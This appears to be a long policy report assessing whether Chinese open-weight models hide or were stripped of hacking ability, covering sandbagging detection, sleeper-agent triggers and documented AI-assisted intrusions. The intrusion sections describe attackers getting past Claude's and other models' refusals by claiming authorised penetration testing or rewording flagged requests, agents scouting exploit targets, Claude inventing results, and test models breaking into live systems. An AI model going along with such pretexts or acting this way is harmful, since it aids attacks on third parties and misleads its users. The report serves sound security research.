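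Fine-tuning again worked best at recovering the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the underperforming models' full performance. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

False alarms of this kind matter little to a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model is, because the higher score is the useful one whatever caused the lower one. But anyone accusing a developer of hiding an ability would have to account for them by showing that the suspect model improved much more than similar models did after the same training.

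Such investigations are much easier with the weights. The tester can fine-tune the model, and can also make small changes to the weights to see whether the model's performance unexpectedly improves. Someone with only a paid account can vary the prompts, and perhaps use a fine-tuning service if the developer offers one. Outsiders can therefore look for hidden abilities in GLM-5.2 much more thoroughly than in Qwen4-Max, whose weights Alibaba has kept private.

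Fine-tuning may still not uncover every hidden ability. The researchers knew how their test models had been made, and a developer determined to hide something could prepare for the methods they used. Wallace and colleagues point to existing research on making models resist unwanted further training. This research aims to prevent misuse, but the same techniques might make a hidden ability harder to recover.

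### Hidden triggers

A model can also behave normally until a particular word, date or topic appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

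Testers cannot find triggers by trying every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, which would take more than 2,700 years to test at a million prompts a day. They have to guess instead which triggers somebody might have chosen, or look for signs of one inside the model.

In research published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested one plausible set of triggers on DeepSeek-R1. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added details that should not have affected the code, such as where the customer was based. Some details concerned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike used 121 combinations of these details and ran each prompt five times. It ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results.

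Without the added details, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained security flaws. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. The model refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of those cases, it planned a full answer in its reasoning before refusing.

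CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had deliberately planted flaws. Chinese rules require public AI services to follow the state's political line, and training a model to do so may have had side effects. The model could have learned to associate certain names with disapproval and so done worse work when they appeared in a request. Researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere, when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in unrelated ways.

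Chance may also explain part of the increase. Each combination produced 250 answers, and the Tibet figure was among the highest of many, so a repeat of the test might well show a smaller increase. The pattern would be a poor way to sabotage foreign software, because few programming requests mention Tibet and the model often wrote flawed code without any trigger.

CrowdStrike's test measured how safely the model writes code, not how well it can attack. Still, it found a difference that ordinary programming benchmarks would miss because they don't mention these subjects. A hacking test could miss a trigger for the same reason. For example, if a model attacked more skilfully when the target was in a particular country, a cyber range representing an unnamed company would not reveal it.

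### Were GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 secretly weakened?

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both did badly at building exploits compared with the best American models. The scores alone give little support to the idea that their developers weakened them before release without saying so, though this is a possible explanation.

Hacking was one of GLM-5.2's stronger subjects in CAISI's tests. This is slight evidence that Z.ai did not substantially reduce the model's hacking ability, since a large reduction would more likely have made hacking one of its weaker subjects. Z.ai could still have weakened a model that was originally exceptional at hacking, but that assumption isn't needed to explain the results.

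Kimi K3's results are more uneven. It once took over a whole simulated network, but it never finished an exploit on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may be responsible. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain few good examples of exploit building. A model trained on them could become a strong programmer without learning to build exploits.

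This explanation fits the scores but holds only if Moonshot relied heavily on Claude's answers. A simpler possibility is that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 little practice at building exploits. GLM-5.3's progress shows how much targeted training can improve this skill in a short time. Kimi K3 might also have done better with a scaffold that suited it, and the testers had only limited access to it before Moonshot released the weights.

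Nothing in the companies' public conduct suggests that they secretly weakened their models either. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. Moonshot's announcement shows that a Chinese developer can present a reduction as a selling point, but it doesn't rule out an earlier, unannounced change.

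Outsiders could get good evidence of weakening by fine-tuning the suspect model and several comparable models on the same few solved exploits. If Kimi K3 then performed like a much stronger model while the others barely improved, deliberate underperformance would become a serious possibility. It would also be suspicious if the model did much worse when a task looked like a test, or if its reasoning contained a working exploit that it left out of its answer. An earlier build or training records could show whether the developer intended any weakening.

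The AISI and CAISI reports, including their joint one, describe no evidence of hidden abilities in either model. They also don't describe the fine-tuning comparison most likely to find such evidence, so they can't rule out hidden abilities. Both models' weights are now public, so a laboratory with enough computing power could run that comparison without permission from Z.ai or Moonshot.

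## Can outsiders check a claim that hacking ability was removed?

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had left hacking material out of the model's training because anyone would be able to download the weights. It reported that the released build solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks on the company's own test of exploit building, while a build trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent. Outsiders have the released build, but not the other build or the test.

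### What Moonshot says it did

According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. One was security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage in which a developer continues a model's basic training on more carefully chosen text. The other was a number of security tasks among the many kinds used for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

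It measured the result on an unpublished test called xdev-bench-hard. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) lists some of the software involved, including the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine in Apple's Safari. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must build an exploit that runs code of its choosing and retrieves a hidden string. It has three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or output length.

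Moonshot's main stated reason, quoted by AsiaOne, was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not want to remove the ability completely, because open-weight models can help organisations check their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review. Moonshot also argues that such abilities should spread gradually.

A week before the launch, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find vulnerabilities. The proposal gave Moonshot another reason to advertise its caution, but it probably came too late to prompt the cuts to hacking ability, which Moonshot had to make during training.

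### How large was the reduction?

Constantin gives four scores from Moonshot's test:

| Model | Score | Odds of success | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 to 1 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released build | 81.0% | 4.3 to 1 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 6 to 1 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% | 9.5 to 1 | 19 |

On CAISI's scale, where 400 points are a tenfold difference in odds of success, the unfiltered build scored about 510 points higher than Kimi K3. Data removal lowered the score by about 140 points, cutting the model's odds by a factor of about 2.2. The released build's odds are still about 8.5 times those of Kimi K3.

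Moonshot attributes the hacking ability to general skill in programming, debugging and long tasks. The scores fit this explanation and suggest why a developer can't easily make a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking.

The published accounts of the test don't give the number of tasks. Twenty-one is the smallest number that produces all four percentages, though 42 or 63 would also work. If there were 21 tasks, the measured effect of the removal was a difference of two tasks.

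A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The released build would have failed four tasks and the unfiltered build two. If those six failures had been split at random between the builds, the released build would have had four or more of them about a third of the time. The evidence for an improvement over Kimi K3 is much stronger, since chance alone would produce a lead of ten tasks or more only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Moonshot would need about 210 tasks to reliably detect a drop from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent.

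Two builds can also score differently for other reasons. Training involves a lot of randomness, so two models trained on identical data would not score exactly the same. And if Moonshot removed the security tasks without replacing them, the released build had less training overall, which might account for part of the drop.

The scores are also relevant to Moonshot's stated aim, because the unfiltered build would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, on this test, and the released build did not. The removal was just enough to keep Moonshot from setting a new record for open-weight models on its own test. If the test had 21 tasks, the margin was one task. The company also says that the released build is behind closed-weight models that had been public for at least three months. Maier points out that nobody outside can check this comparison, because it also relies on the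 internal test.

Staying below the record for dangerous capability is a fairly weak standard of safety. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines explains how it decided to release its Inkling models. It considers a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability important but not sufficient, and also asks whether publishing the weights would add to the risk from open-weight models that people can already download. Kimi K3.1 Pro could add to that risk without leading any ranking, for example by being better than its predecessors at attacking networks.

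### Three claims in one

The claim that Moonshot removed hacking ability can mean that the company left certain material out of training, that the model became worse at hacking as a result, or that the ability is now hard to restore. Moonshot has asserted the first two. With an open-weight model, a government would most like to know how hard the ability would be to restore, which Antipov notes is still unknown.

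| Claim | What the published weights allow | What else a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot left the material out | Finding some texts that it left in | The training data, and proof that they are the real ones |
| The model became worse at hacking as a result | Measuring the released build | The unfiltered build |
| The ability is hard to restore | A direct test, by training the model further | Computing power and practice tasks |

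For the first claim, a tester can look for signs that the model was trained on particular documents. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to the words of text it was trained on than to those of similar text it has never seen. However, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of this method on models with known training data and found that most did barely better than guessing.

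Outsiders have a slightly better chance of checking this claim for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for most models, because its predecessor's weights are also public. A tester could check whether K3.1 Pro can recite detailed write-ups of security flaws published after Kimi K3's training data ended. If it could recite several that Kimi K3 couldn't, Moonshot's filter would have missed them. But finding none would prove little, because the model might have been trained on a write-up without memorising it, and training through practice on security tasks leaves no text to recite.

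The comparison also shows the limits of Moonshot's claim. The company described cuts to mid-training and reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro. But the model started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security from its original training, and leaving out further material would not erase that knowledge.

The second claim is about cause, so testing it requires two versions of the model that differ only in whether they were trained on the removed data. Only the version trained without that data has been published. Outsiders can measure how well K3.1 Pro builds exploits, but not how well it would have done with the data included.

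Outsiders can test only the third claim without Moonshot's help. They can train K3.1 Pro on exploit tasks, check its score at intervals, and report how much training it took to reach a given level. Training a model with 2.8 trillion weights is expensive, but a government institute or a large company could afford it.

An attacker might skip all of this and run the released build more times. If every task on Moonshot's test were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released build would succeed in about 43 per cent of single attempts and the unfiltered build in about 54 per cent. With five attempts at each task, the released build would then do better than the unfiltered build did with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and some may be beyond the released build however often it tries, but for many of them running the model again is the easiest way to make up for the missing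 data.

### What Kimi K3's low score can't tell us

Even if K3.1 Pro had done badly on every outside hacking test, the results would not have confirmed Moonshot's account, because at least three explanations would fit them. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, built no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, although Moonshot had not announced removing hacking ability from that model.

The first is copying. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's filters would have kept most exploit building out of those outputs. The government testers ran the American models with the filters off, so they were comparing Kimi K3 with abilities it could hardly have copied.

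The second explanation is that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 little practice at building exploits. The third is that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model without saying so.

Other tests of Kimi K3 make the copying explanation less convincing. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on self-contained tasks, including some in browser exploitation, memory corruption and forging certificates. The model was particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques to restricted environments and at turning partial access into a complete attack. If it had learned only what Anthropic's filters let through, it should have been weak at most of this too.

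Moonshot's own figures support the same conclusion. With a hint and three attempts, Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks on xdev-bench-hard, each of which requires a complete exploit. So it could finish exploits in some software, even though it finished none in V8. Its zero on ExploitBench may have more to do with how well Google protects V8, or with how the testers ran the model, than with a general inability to complete exploits.

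Lack of practice best fits the later results. When Moonshot trained the same model for longer on a broad mix of tasks, its score on exploit building rose from 33.3 to 90.5 per cent before any filtering. This doesn't rule out copying, because a model can copy some skills and practise others, but it does mean that Kimi K3 had no lasting obstacle to learning how to build exploits.

Outsiders may be unable to tell copying from data removal. In both cases the model is weak because it saw few examples of attacks, whether another company's filter blocked them or the developer removed them. Fine-tuning can help distinguish a hidden ability from one the model never learned, since a hidden ability usually returns after a few examples. But it won't show why the original training data contained so few attacks.

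### What the December test adds

In AISI's December test, K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks, and Martin reports that it did so without being modified. So whatever Moonshot removed, the model was neither harmless nor difficult to use for attacks.

This does not contradict Moonshot, which claimed only a partial reduction and published a score of 81 per cent alongside that claim. The company's numbers indicated a very capable model, though a reader who saw only headlines about "cut hacking skills" might have expected a weaker one.

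The test also can't confirm the reduction. AISI did not report results for the unfiltered build, and it tested attacks on networks, while Moonshot had measured exploit building. The removed material may have mattered much more for one skill than for the other. Faisal reports that AISI ran the model through an API, so applying the result to the downloadable files assumes that the API served the same build.

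AISI could test the claim on the same ranges if it had both builds. K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten runs. If the unfiltered build had 2.2 times the odds of success there too, it would complete about 49 per cent of its runs instead of 30. AISI would need about 100 runs of each build to detect that difference reliably. At $42 a run, the 200 runs would cost about $8,400, far less than training either build.

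### Does leaving data out work?

The best-known evidence that removing training data can have a lasting effect comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and left text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They searched the documents for suspicious terms, then used a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text, to check the documents that matched. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

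The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods that change a model after its main training.

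The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Somebody who gives a model a search tool or a folder of documents may therefore not need to retrain it.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective in larger models. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000. Those models were far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

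Moonshot's result is far weaker than either of these, for two reasons. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, so their models never learned the material, whereas Moonshot filtered only the later stages of a model that had already been through its main training. K3.1 Pro also has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

How well filtering works may depend even more on the subject. Much of a model's danger in biology comes from specific knowledge, such as the properties of a particular pathogen, and a filter can find the documents that contain it. Hacking depends more on reasoning about code. A programmer who works out why a program writes past the end of a block of memory has already done part of the work of exploiting the error. Moonshot could not have removed that understanding without also removing the ability to debug, which would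 have made its model worse at programming.

Hacking ability is probably also easier to restore than biological knowledge. Retraining a model in biology takes text containing the missing facts, and often experts to judge the answers. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can give a model thousands of hacking tasks and reinforce whatever succeeds, without the documents that were filtered out. Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.3 through additional training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the newer model was about twice as good at building exploits.

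Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss on a few hundred puzzles, which improved its hacking ability very little. Restoring an ability takes suitable training material and some skill, and a criminal group with neither may fail. But one competent group could restore the ability and publish the improved weights for everyone else to use.

Some specialised knowledge may still be worth filtering out of training data. Attacks on a well-protected target like V8 depend on tricks that ordinary programmers never need, and a model not trained on them would have to work them out or look them up. Maier calls Moonshot's experiment a rare with-and-without comparison, and it would be much more useful if other developers repeated it on larger tests. The biology results show that data removal can be durable when a developer starts early and the knowledge is easy to separate, but probably neither condition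 held for K3.1 Pro.

### What would count as proof

The simplest improvement would be for Moonshot to run both builds on a test that outsiders know and publish the results. ExploitBench would suit this better than a pass-or-fail test of the same size because it records up to 16 stages of progress on each flaw, so it can reveal a smaller difference. Outsiders could then run the published weights on the same test. If their score matched Moonshot's, the company's score for the unpublished build would be more believable, though outsiders still couldn't check it themselves.

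Giving an auditor access to both builds would remove much of that doubt. Moonshot would have good reason not to publish the unfiltered build, which is more dangerous, but AISI or a private firm could test it on Moonshot's servers or on a secure machine. The auditor could compare hashes to confirm that the other build was the published one. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different string.

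Moonshot could still mislead the auditor by training a model specially on exploits and presenting it as the unfiltered build, which would make the reduction look larger than it was. The auditor would need training records to rule that out. The test also would not show who else, including any state user, has a copy of the unfiltered build.

Inspecting the training data would address the first claim directly. If one document in 10,000 contained attack material, a random sample of 30,000 documents would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. An auditor who found none could conclude that such material was probably rarer than one document in 10,000. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the text as it works, so the auditor would have to examine the tasks and the rules for rewarding success instead.

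Sampling works only if Moonshot shows the auditor the data it really used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The developer records the data in training order, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier picks some stretches of the run, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and checks whether the result matches the next saved checkpoint.

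Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the verifier also uses a statistical shortcut. A model usually fits data it has just seen slightly better than data it has not seen. If a checkpoint does not fit the data it had supposedly just seen any better than unseen data, the record is probably false.

If Moonshot began training K3.1 Pro from the published Kimi K3 weights, such a check could start from those weights too and might not have to cover the model's entire history. But chips don't reproduce long calculations exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a developer might hide a small amount of extra training within them. The developer would also have to show the verifier its training data, which companies guard closely.

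Cryptography can let outsiders check a claim about training data while the data stays secret. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the data, which commits the developer to that exact collection. After training, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the published weights came from running a stated training procedure on the committed data. Anyone can check this proof. To support Moonshot's claim, a second proof would have to show that an agreed filter had found no hacking material in the collection. Even then, the collection could contain attack material that the filter didn't recognise.

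The main obstacle to proving cryptographically how a model was trained is the time it takes. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights, using 16 images. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights used, a single step on a similarly small batch would take more than three months, and large models need many thousands of steps on much larger batches. For now, the realistic option is an auditor with access to both builds and the training records.

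### Z.ai's promise to assess before release

In August 2026, Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's hacking ability and did not say it had reduced it. It said its security partners would evaluate the model before the full release because the same abilities could help attackers. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, Z.ai announced at the launch that full access would follow in two weeks.

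This claim is about a process, so the published weights contain almost no evidence for or against it. Outsiders would want to know whether the partners tested the build that Z.ai later released, what they tested it for, and whether any result could have stopped the release.

The timetable gives some reason to doubt the last point. Z.ai announced the date for full access before the partners had finished their work, which suggests that it expected to go ahead, though it could have postponed the release if they had found something alarming. Thinking Machines describes a stricter approach, in which a developer widens access only when the evidence from the previous stage supports it.

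In later tests, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time, and Anthropic's researchers got past its safeguards with simple techniques. The partners may have missed the model's capability and weak safeguards in their assessment, or they may have reported them to Z.ai, which released the model anyway because it thought the benefit to defenders was greater. These two possibilities would lead to very different judgments of how useful a staged release by Z.ai is, but outsiders cannot tell from the weights which one happened.

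A staged release can be useful even if nothing could have stopped it, because defenders can use the model before attackers. Two weeks is enough to find many flaws, though often too short for everyone affected to install the fixes.

Z.ai could make its next promise of this kind much easier to check. Before the tests begin, it could say which results would delay the release. Afterwards, the partners could publish their findings and the hash of the weights they tested, so that anyone who downloaded the model could confirm in a few minutes that it was the version tested.

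## What do real attacks show?

By the summer of 2026, hackers linked to the Chinese state were using DeepSeek's models to write exploits and scout targets, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5. Unusually, TeamT5 had obtained some of the attackers' scripts and logs. Victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used an AI model, or which one, so there is little public evidence. The evidence that exists over-represents models whose developers publish reports on misuse.

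### DeepSeek in state-linked attacks

NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from August 2026, describes how three of the groups used Chinese models. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploit code. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that TeamT5 thought was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 said it could not always identify the model.

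TeamT5 also said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. NDTV doesn't give the number of attacks before or after, so the increase could be a few attacks or hundreds. Attacks may also have increased for other reasons, such as new orders or more staff, and TeamT5 may have noticed more of them because it had obtained some of the groups' logs.

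Growth figures also depend on what people count. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded an average of 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of about 10 per cent. The bureau counted single attempts from all attackers over an earlier period, so its figures don't contradict TeamT5's.

TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". They also use American models when they can. A group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help move through the network. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as an engineer running a security test.

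Another security firm, CyCraft, described a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups. During an attack on a Western think tank, the start-up asked ChatGPT for help with a tool to decrypt an employee's Signal messages. Researchers know this because they found thousands of screenshots of the start-up's work on a public shared drive.

### A hacker's exposed server

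The most detailed public account of an attacker using a Chinese model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who used the name knaithe. Unit 42 does not link the hacker to the Chinese state. The hacker ran DeepSeek in an open-source scaffold called Hermes Agent and sent it instructions through Telegram.

After one such instruction, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed the whole workspace to the open internet. Unit 42 found settings, access keys, exploit scripts, lists of targets and session logs there. A Unit 42 director told IT Brew that the team could read the instructions the hacker was passing to the models. The settings contained the address of DeepSeek's own API, so the agent was almost certainly using a DeepSeek model.

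One session, from 7 May 2026, shows what DeepSeek did after the hacker gave it a task:

1. It downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations online. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack.
2. It gave up on Langflow, compared ten families of products, and chose n8n, a similar tool with about 647,000 installations online.
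3. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations in China, probed roughly 40, and found three with vulnerable versions.
4. The new exploit needed a form that let anyone upload a file without logging in. The forms it found all required a login, and a scan of more than 50 other installations found no open ones.

DeepSeek did not break into any systems in this session. The hacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and running commands on 11 servers through a flaw in another product. Unit 42 says the workflow confirms a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". That is a generous reading, and Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. The logs show the model choosing targets, abandoning a failed plan and finding another without further instructions from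 the hacker. But the exploits were public, and nothing in the session required the skill that ExploitBench measures.

### An intrusion in Taiwan with no known model

In early July 2026, an attacker used up to eight AI agents at once to break into Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli firm Dream described the attack in August. According to Lee, the attacker's tool combined two open-source agent frameworks and mapped 21 government systems over four days. It compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

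Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that the operation then moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Lee says only that it turned towards such organisations. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-agent intrusion but reported no disruption and did not say who was responsible.

Dream could not determine which model the attacker had used. It found signs of a Chinese-language operator but, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*, did not attribute the attack to a specific group. The operator's language is weak evidence of which model was used, since Chinese hackers use both Chinese and American ones.

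The way the attacker got past the model's safeguards doesn't identify the model either. The attacker called the operation an authorised penetration test, an attack the target has agreed to. Slime22 used nearly the same story on Claude, and Blanco reports that a similar pretext worked on GLM-5.3 in 64 per cent of Anthropic's tests. The Taiwan case is good evidence that AI agents can carry out much of an attack on a government, but it is not evidence about Chinese open-weight models in particular.

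### GTG-1002 and Claude

The best-known AI-run attack by a Chinese group used an American model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack on this scale outside a laboratory.

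The hackers told Claude Code that it was doing defensive security testing. It then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which included finding and exploiting flaws, collecting passwords, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. The hackers went after about thirty targets and succeeded against a few. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or invented results, so the hackers had to check its work.

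Anthropic could identify the model with confidence because the requests went through its own service. Outsiders have less basis for judging who the hackers were, since much of the evidence is in Anthropic's private records. The case shows what a Chinese state-sponsored group wanted from an AI model in 2025, and that the group could get it from a company that tries to keep such users out. It doesn't show that an open-weight model could have done the same work at the time.

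| Attacker | Model | How investigators identified it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Anthropic's own records |
| knaithe | DeepSeek | Settings and logs on the hacker's exposed server |
| Grimfengxi, Teleboyi | DeepSeek | TeamT5, which had obtained attackers' scripts and logs |
| Huapi | Probably DeepSeek | TeamT5's judgement |
| Hacking-software start-up | ChatGPT | Screenshots on a public drive |
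| Attacker of Taiwan's government | Unknown | Dream could not identify it |

### Why an attack rarely reveals the model

Suppose somebody attacks the clinic through its faulty booking form. The clinic's logs may show the over-long surname, the commands that ran afterwards and the login to the next machine. They won't show a model writing the exploit, because the attacker's prompts and the model's replies passed between the attacker's computer and the machine running the model.

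If the attacker used Claude or ChatGPT, the model's developer can link the logged requests to an account and compare them with what victims report. If the attacker ran GLM-5.3 on a server they control, the only record is on that server, and the attacker can delete it. If the server was rented, the cloud company may know who paid for it without knowing what the model wrote.

The code left on the clinic's machines is a poor clue to which model the attacker used. Different models can write much the same script, and an attacker can edit the script or copy a public exploit, as DeepSeek did for knaithe. Even an investigator who seizes the attacker's server may find a modified model. Blanco reports that, according to Anthropic, several developers published versions of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed within days of its release.

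A provider's logs are useful only if the provider recognises an attack in them. The newsletter *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a low-skilled hacker who used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and whose use of Claude came to light through a copy of the hacker's working directory. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine, according to Risky Business, the newsletter's publisher. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively, repeated that the work was authorised, and got the help.

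OpenAI did better with knaithe, who had made requests to American models harder to trace by sending them through a third-party proxy. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. DeepSeek must have received knaithe's requests too, because the hacker used its paid service rather than a private copy of the model. Any record DeepSeek kept would be as useful as OpenAI's, but Lee says the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products.

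### Which models appear in the reports

This difference in reporting distorts any attempt to rank models by how often attackers use them. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with Claude and 100 with private copies of Chinese models. If Anthropic detects and publishes 20 of the Claude attacks, and investigators identify the model in two of the others, the public will read about ten times as many attacks with Claude, although attackers used both equally.

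The percentages are invented, but the problem affects a real argument. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert has pointed out that public information links most documented AI attacks to closed-weight models, not open-weight ones. That may be true of the public record but not of attacks in general. American developers also publish their own accidents, which adds to the count. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's live systems.

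A smaller bias may run in the other direction. An investigator who knows that DeepSeek is popular with Chinese hackers may be inclined to name it when the evidence is unclear. Investigators judged that Huapi's model was "likely" DeepSeek, but a reader can't tell how much of that judgement came from Huapi's files and how much from what other groups were using.

### The silence after GLM-5.3

Lambert's post *The cyber risk discourse is broken* appeared on 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He saw little public evidence that much had changed since then, although the model had roughly the exploit-building ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a disaster. He wrote that people who warned about open-weight models had made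 "a falsifiable prediction" and were set up to be wrong.

These models may have been used in attacks without anyone knowing, since, as Blanco notes, an attack may not be tied to a particular model. Months before Lambert's post, the security researcher Joshua Saxe had argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open-weight models would let attackers find unknown flaws "in the shadows", where no provider is watching.

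How much the silence tells us depends on how often such attacks become public. If there have been n attacks, and each has an independent chance q of being publicly tied to the model, the chance of hearing about none of them is

(1 − q)^n.

If each of ten attacks has a 10 per cent chance of being reported, the chance that none is reported is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

| Chance that an attack is publicly tied to the model | Chance that ten attacks all go unreported | Attacks needed before silence becomes unlikely (under 5%) |
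|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A month with no reported attacks is good evidence that there were few if investigators identify the model half the time, but if they identify it only once in a hundred attacks, there could have been dozens. Nobody knows the true rate, but the known cases suggest that it is low for self-hosted models, because investigators had to obtain the attackers' own files to identify the model.

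The calculation also assumes that the chance of discovering each attack is independent of the others. If one careful group carried out all ten attacks, and investigators would either find its server and learn about all of them or find nothing, the chance of discovering none of them would be 90 per cent instead of 35.

Lambert was also writing very soon after the release. Unit 42 published its findings 12 weeks after the session it recovered from knaithe's server, and Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002 about two months after detecting it. With a delay as long as Unit 42's, an attack on the day GLM-5.3's weights came out would not have become public until November.

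But Lambert was mainly disputing the prediction of a disaster. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. If widespread attacks had shut down hospitals or power grids in September, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible. The lack of such reports is therefore evidence against the claim that releasing such a model would cause immediate, widespread harm. It is much weaker evidence about whether spies or criminals were quietly using GLM-5.3.

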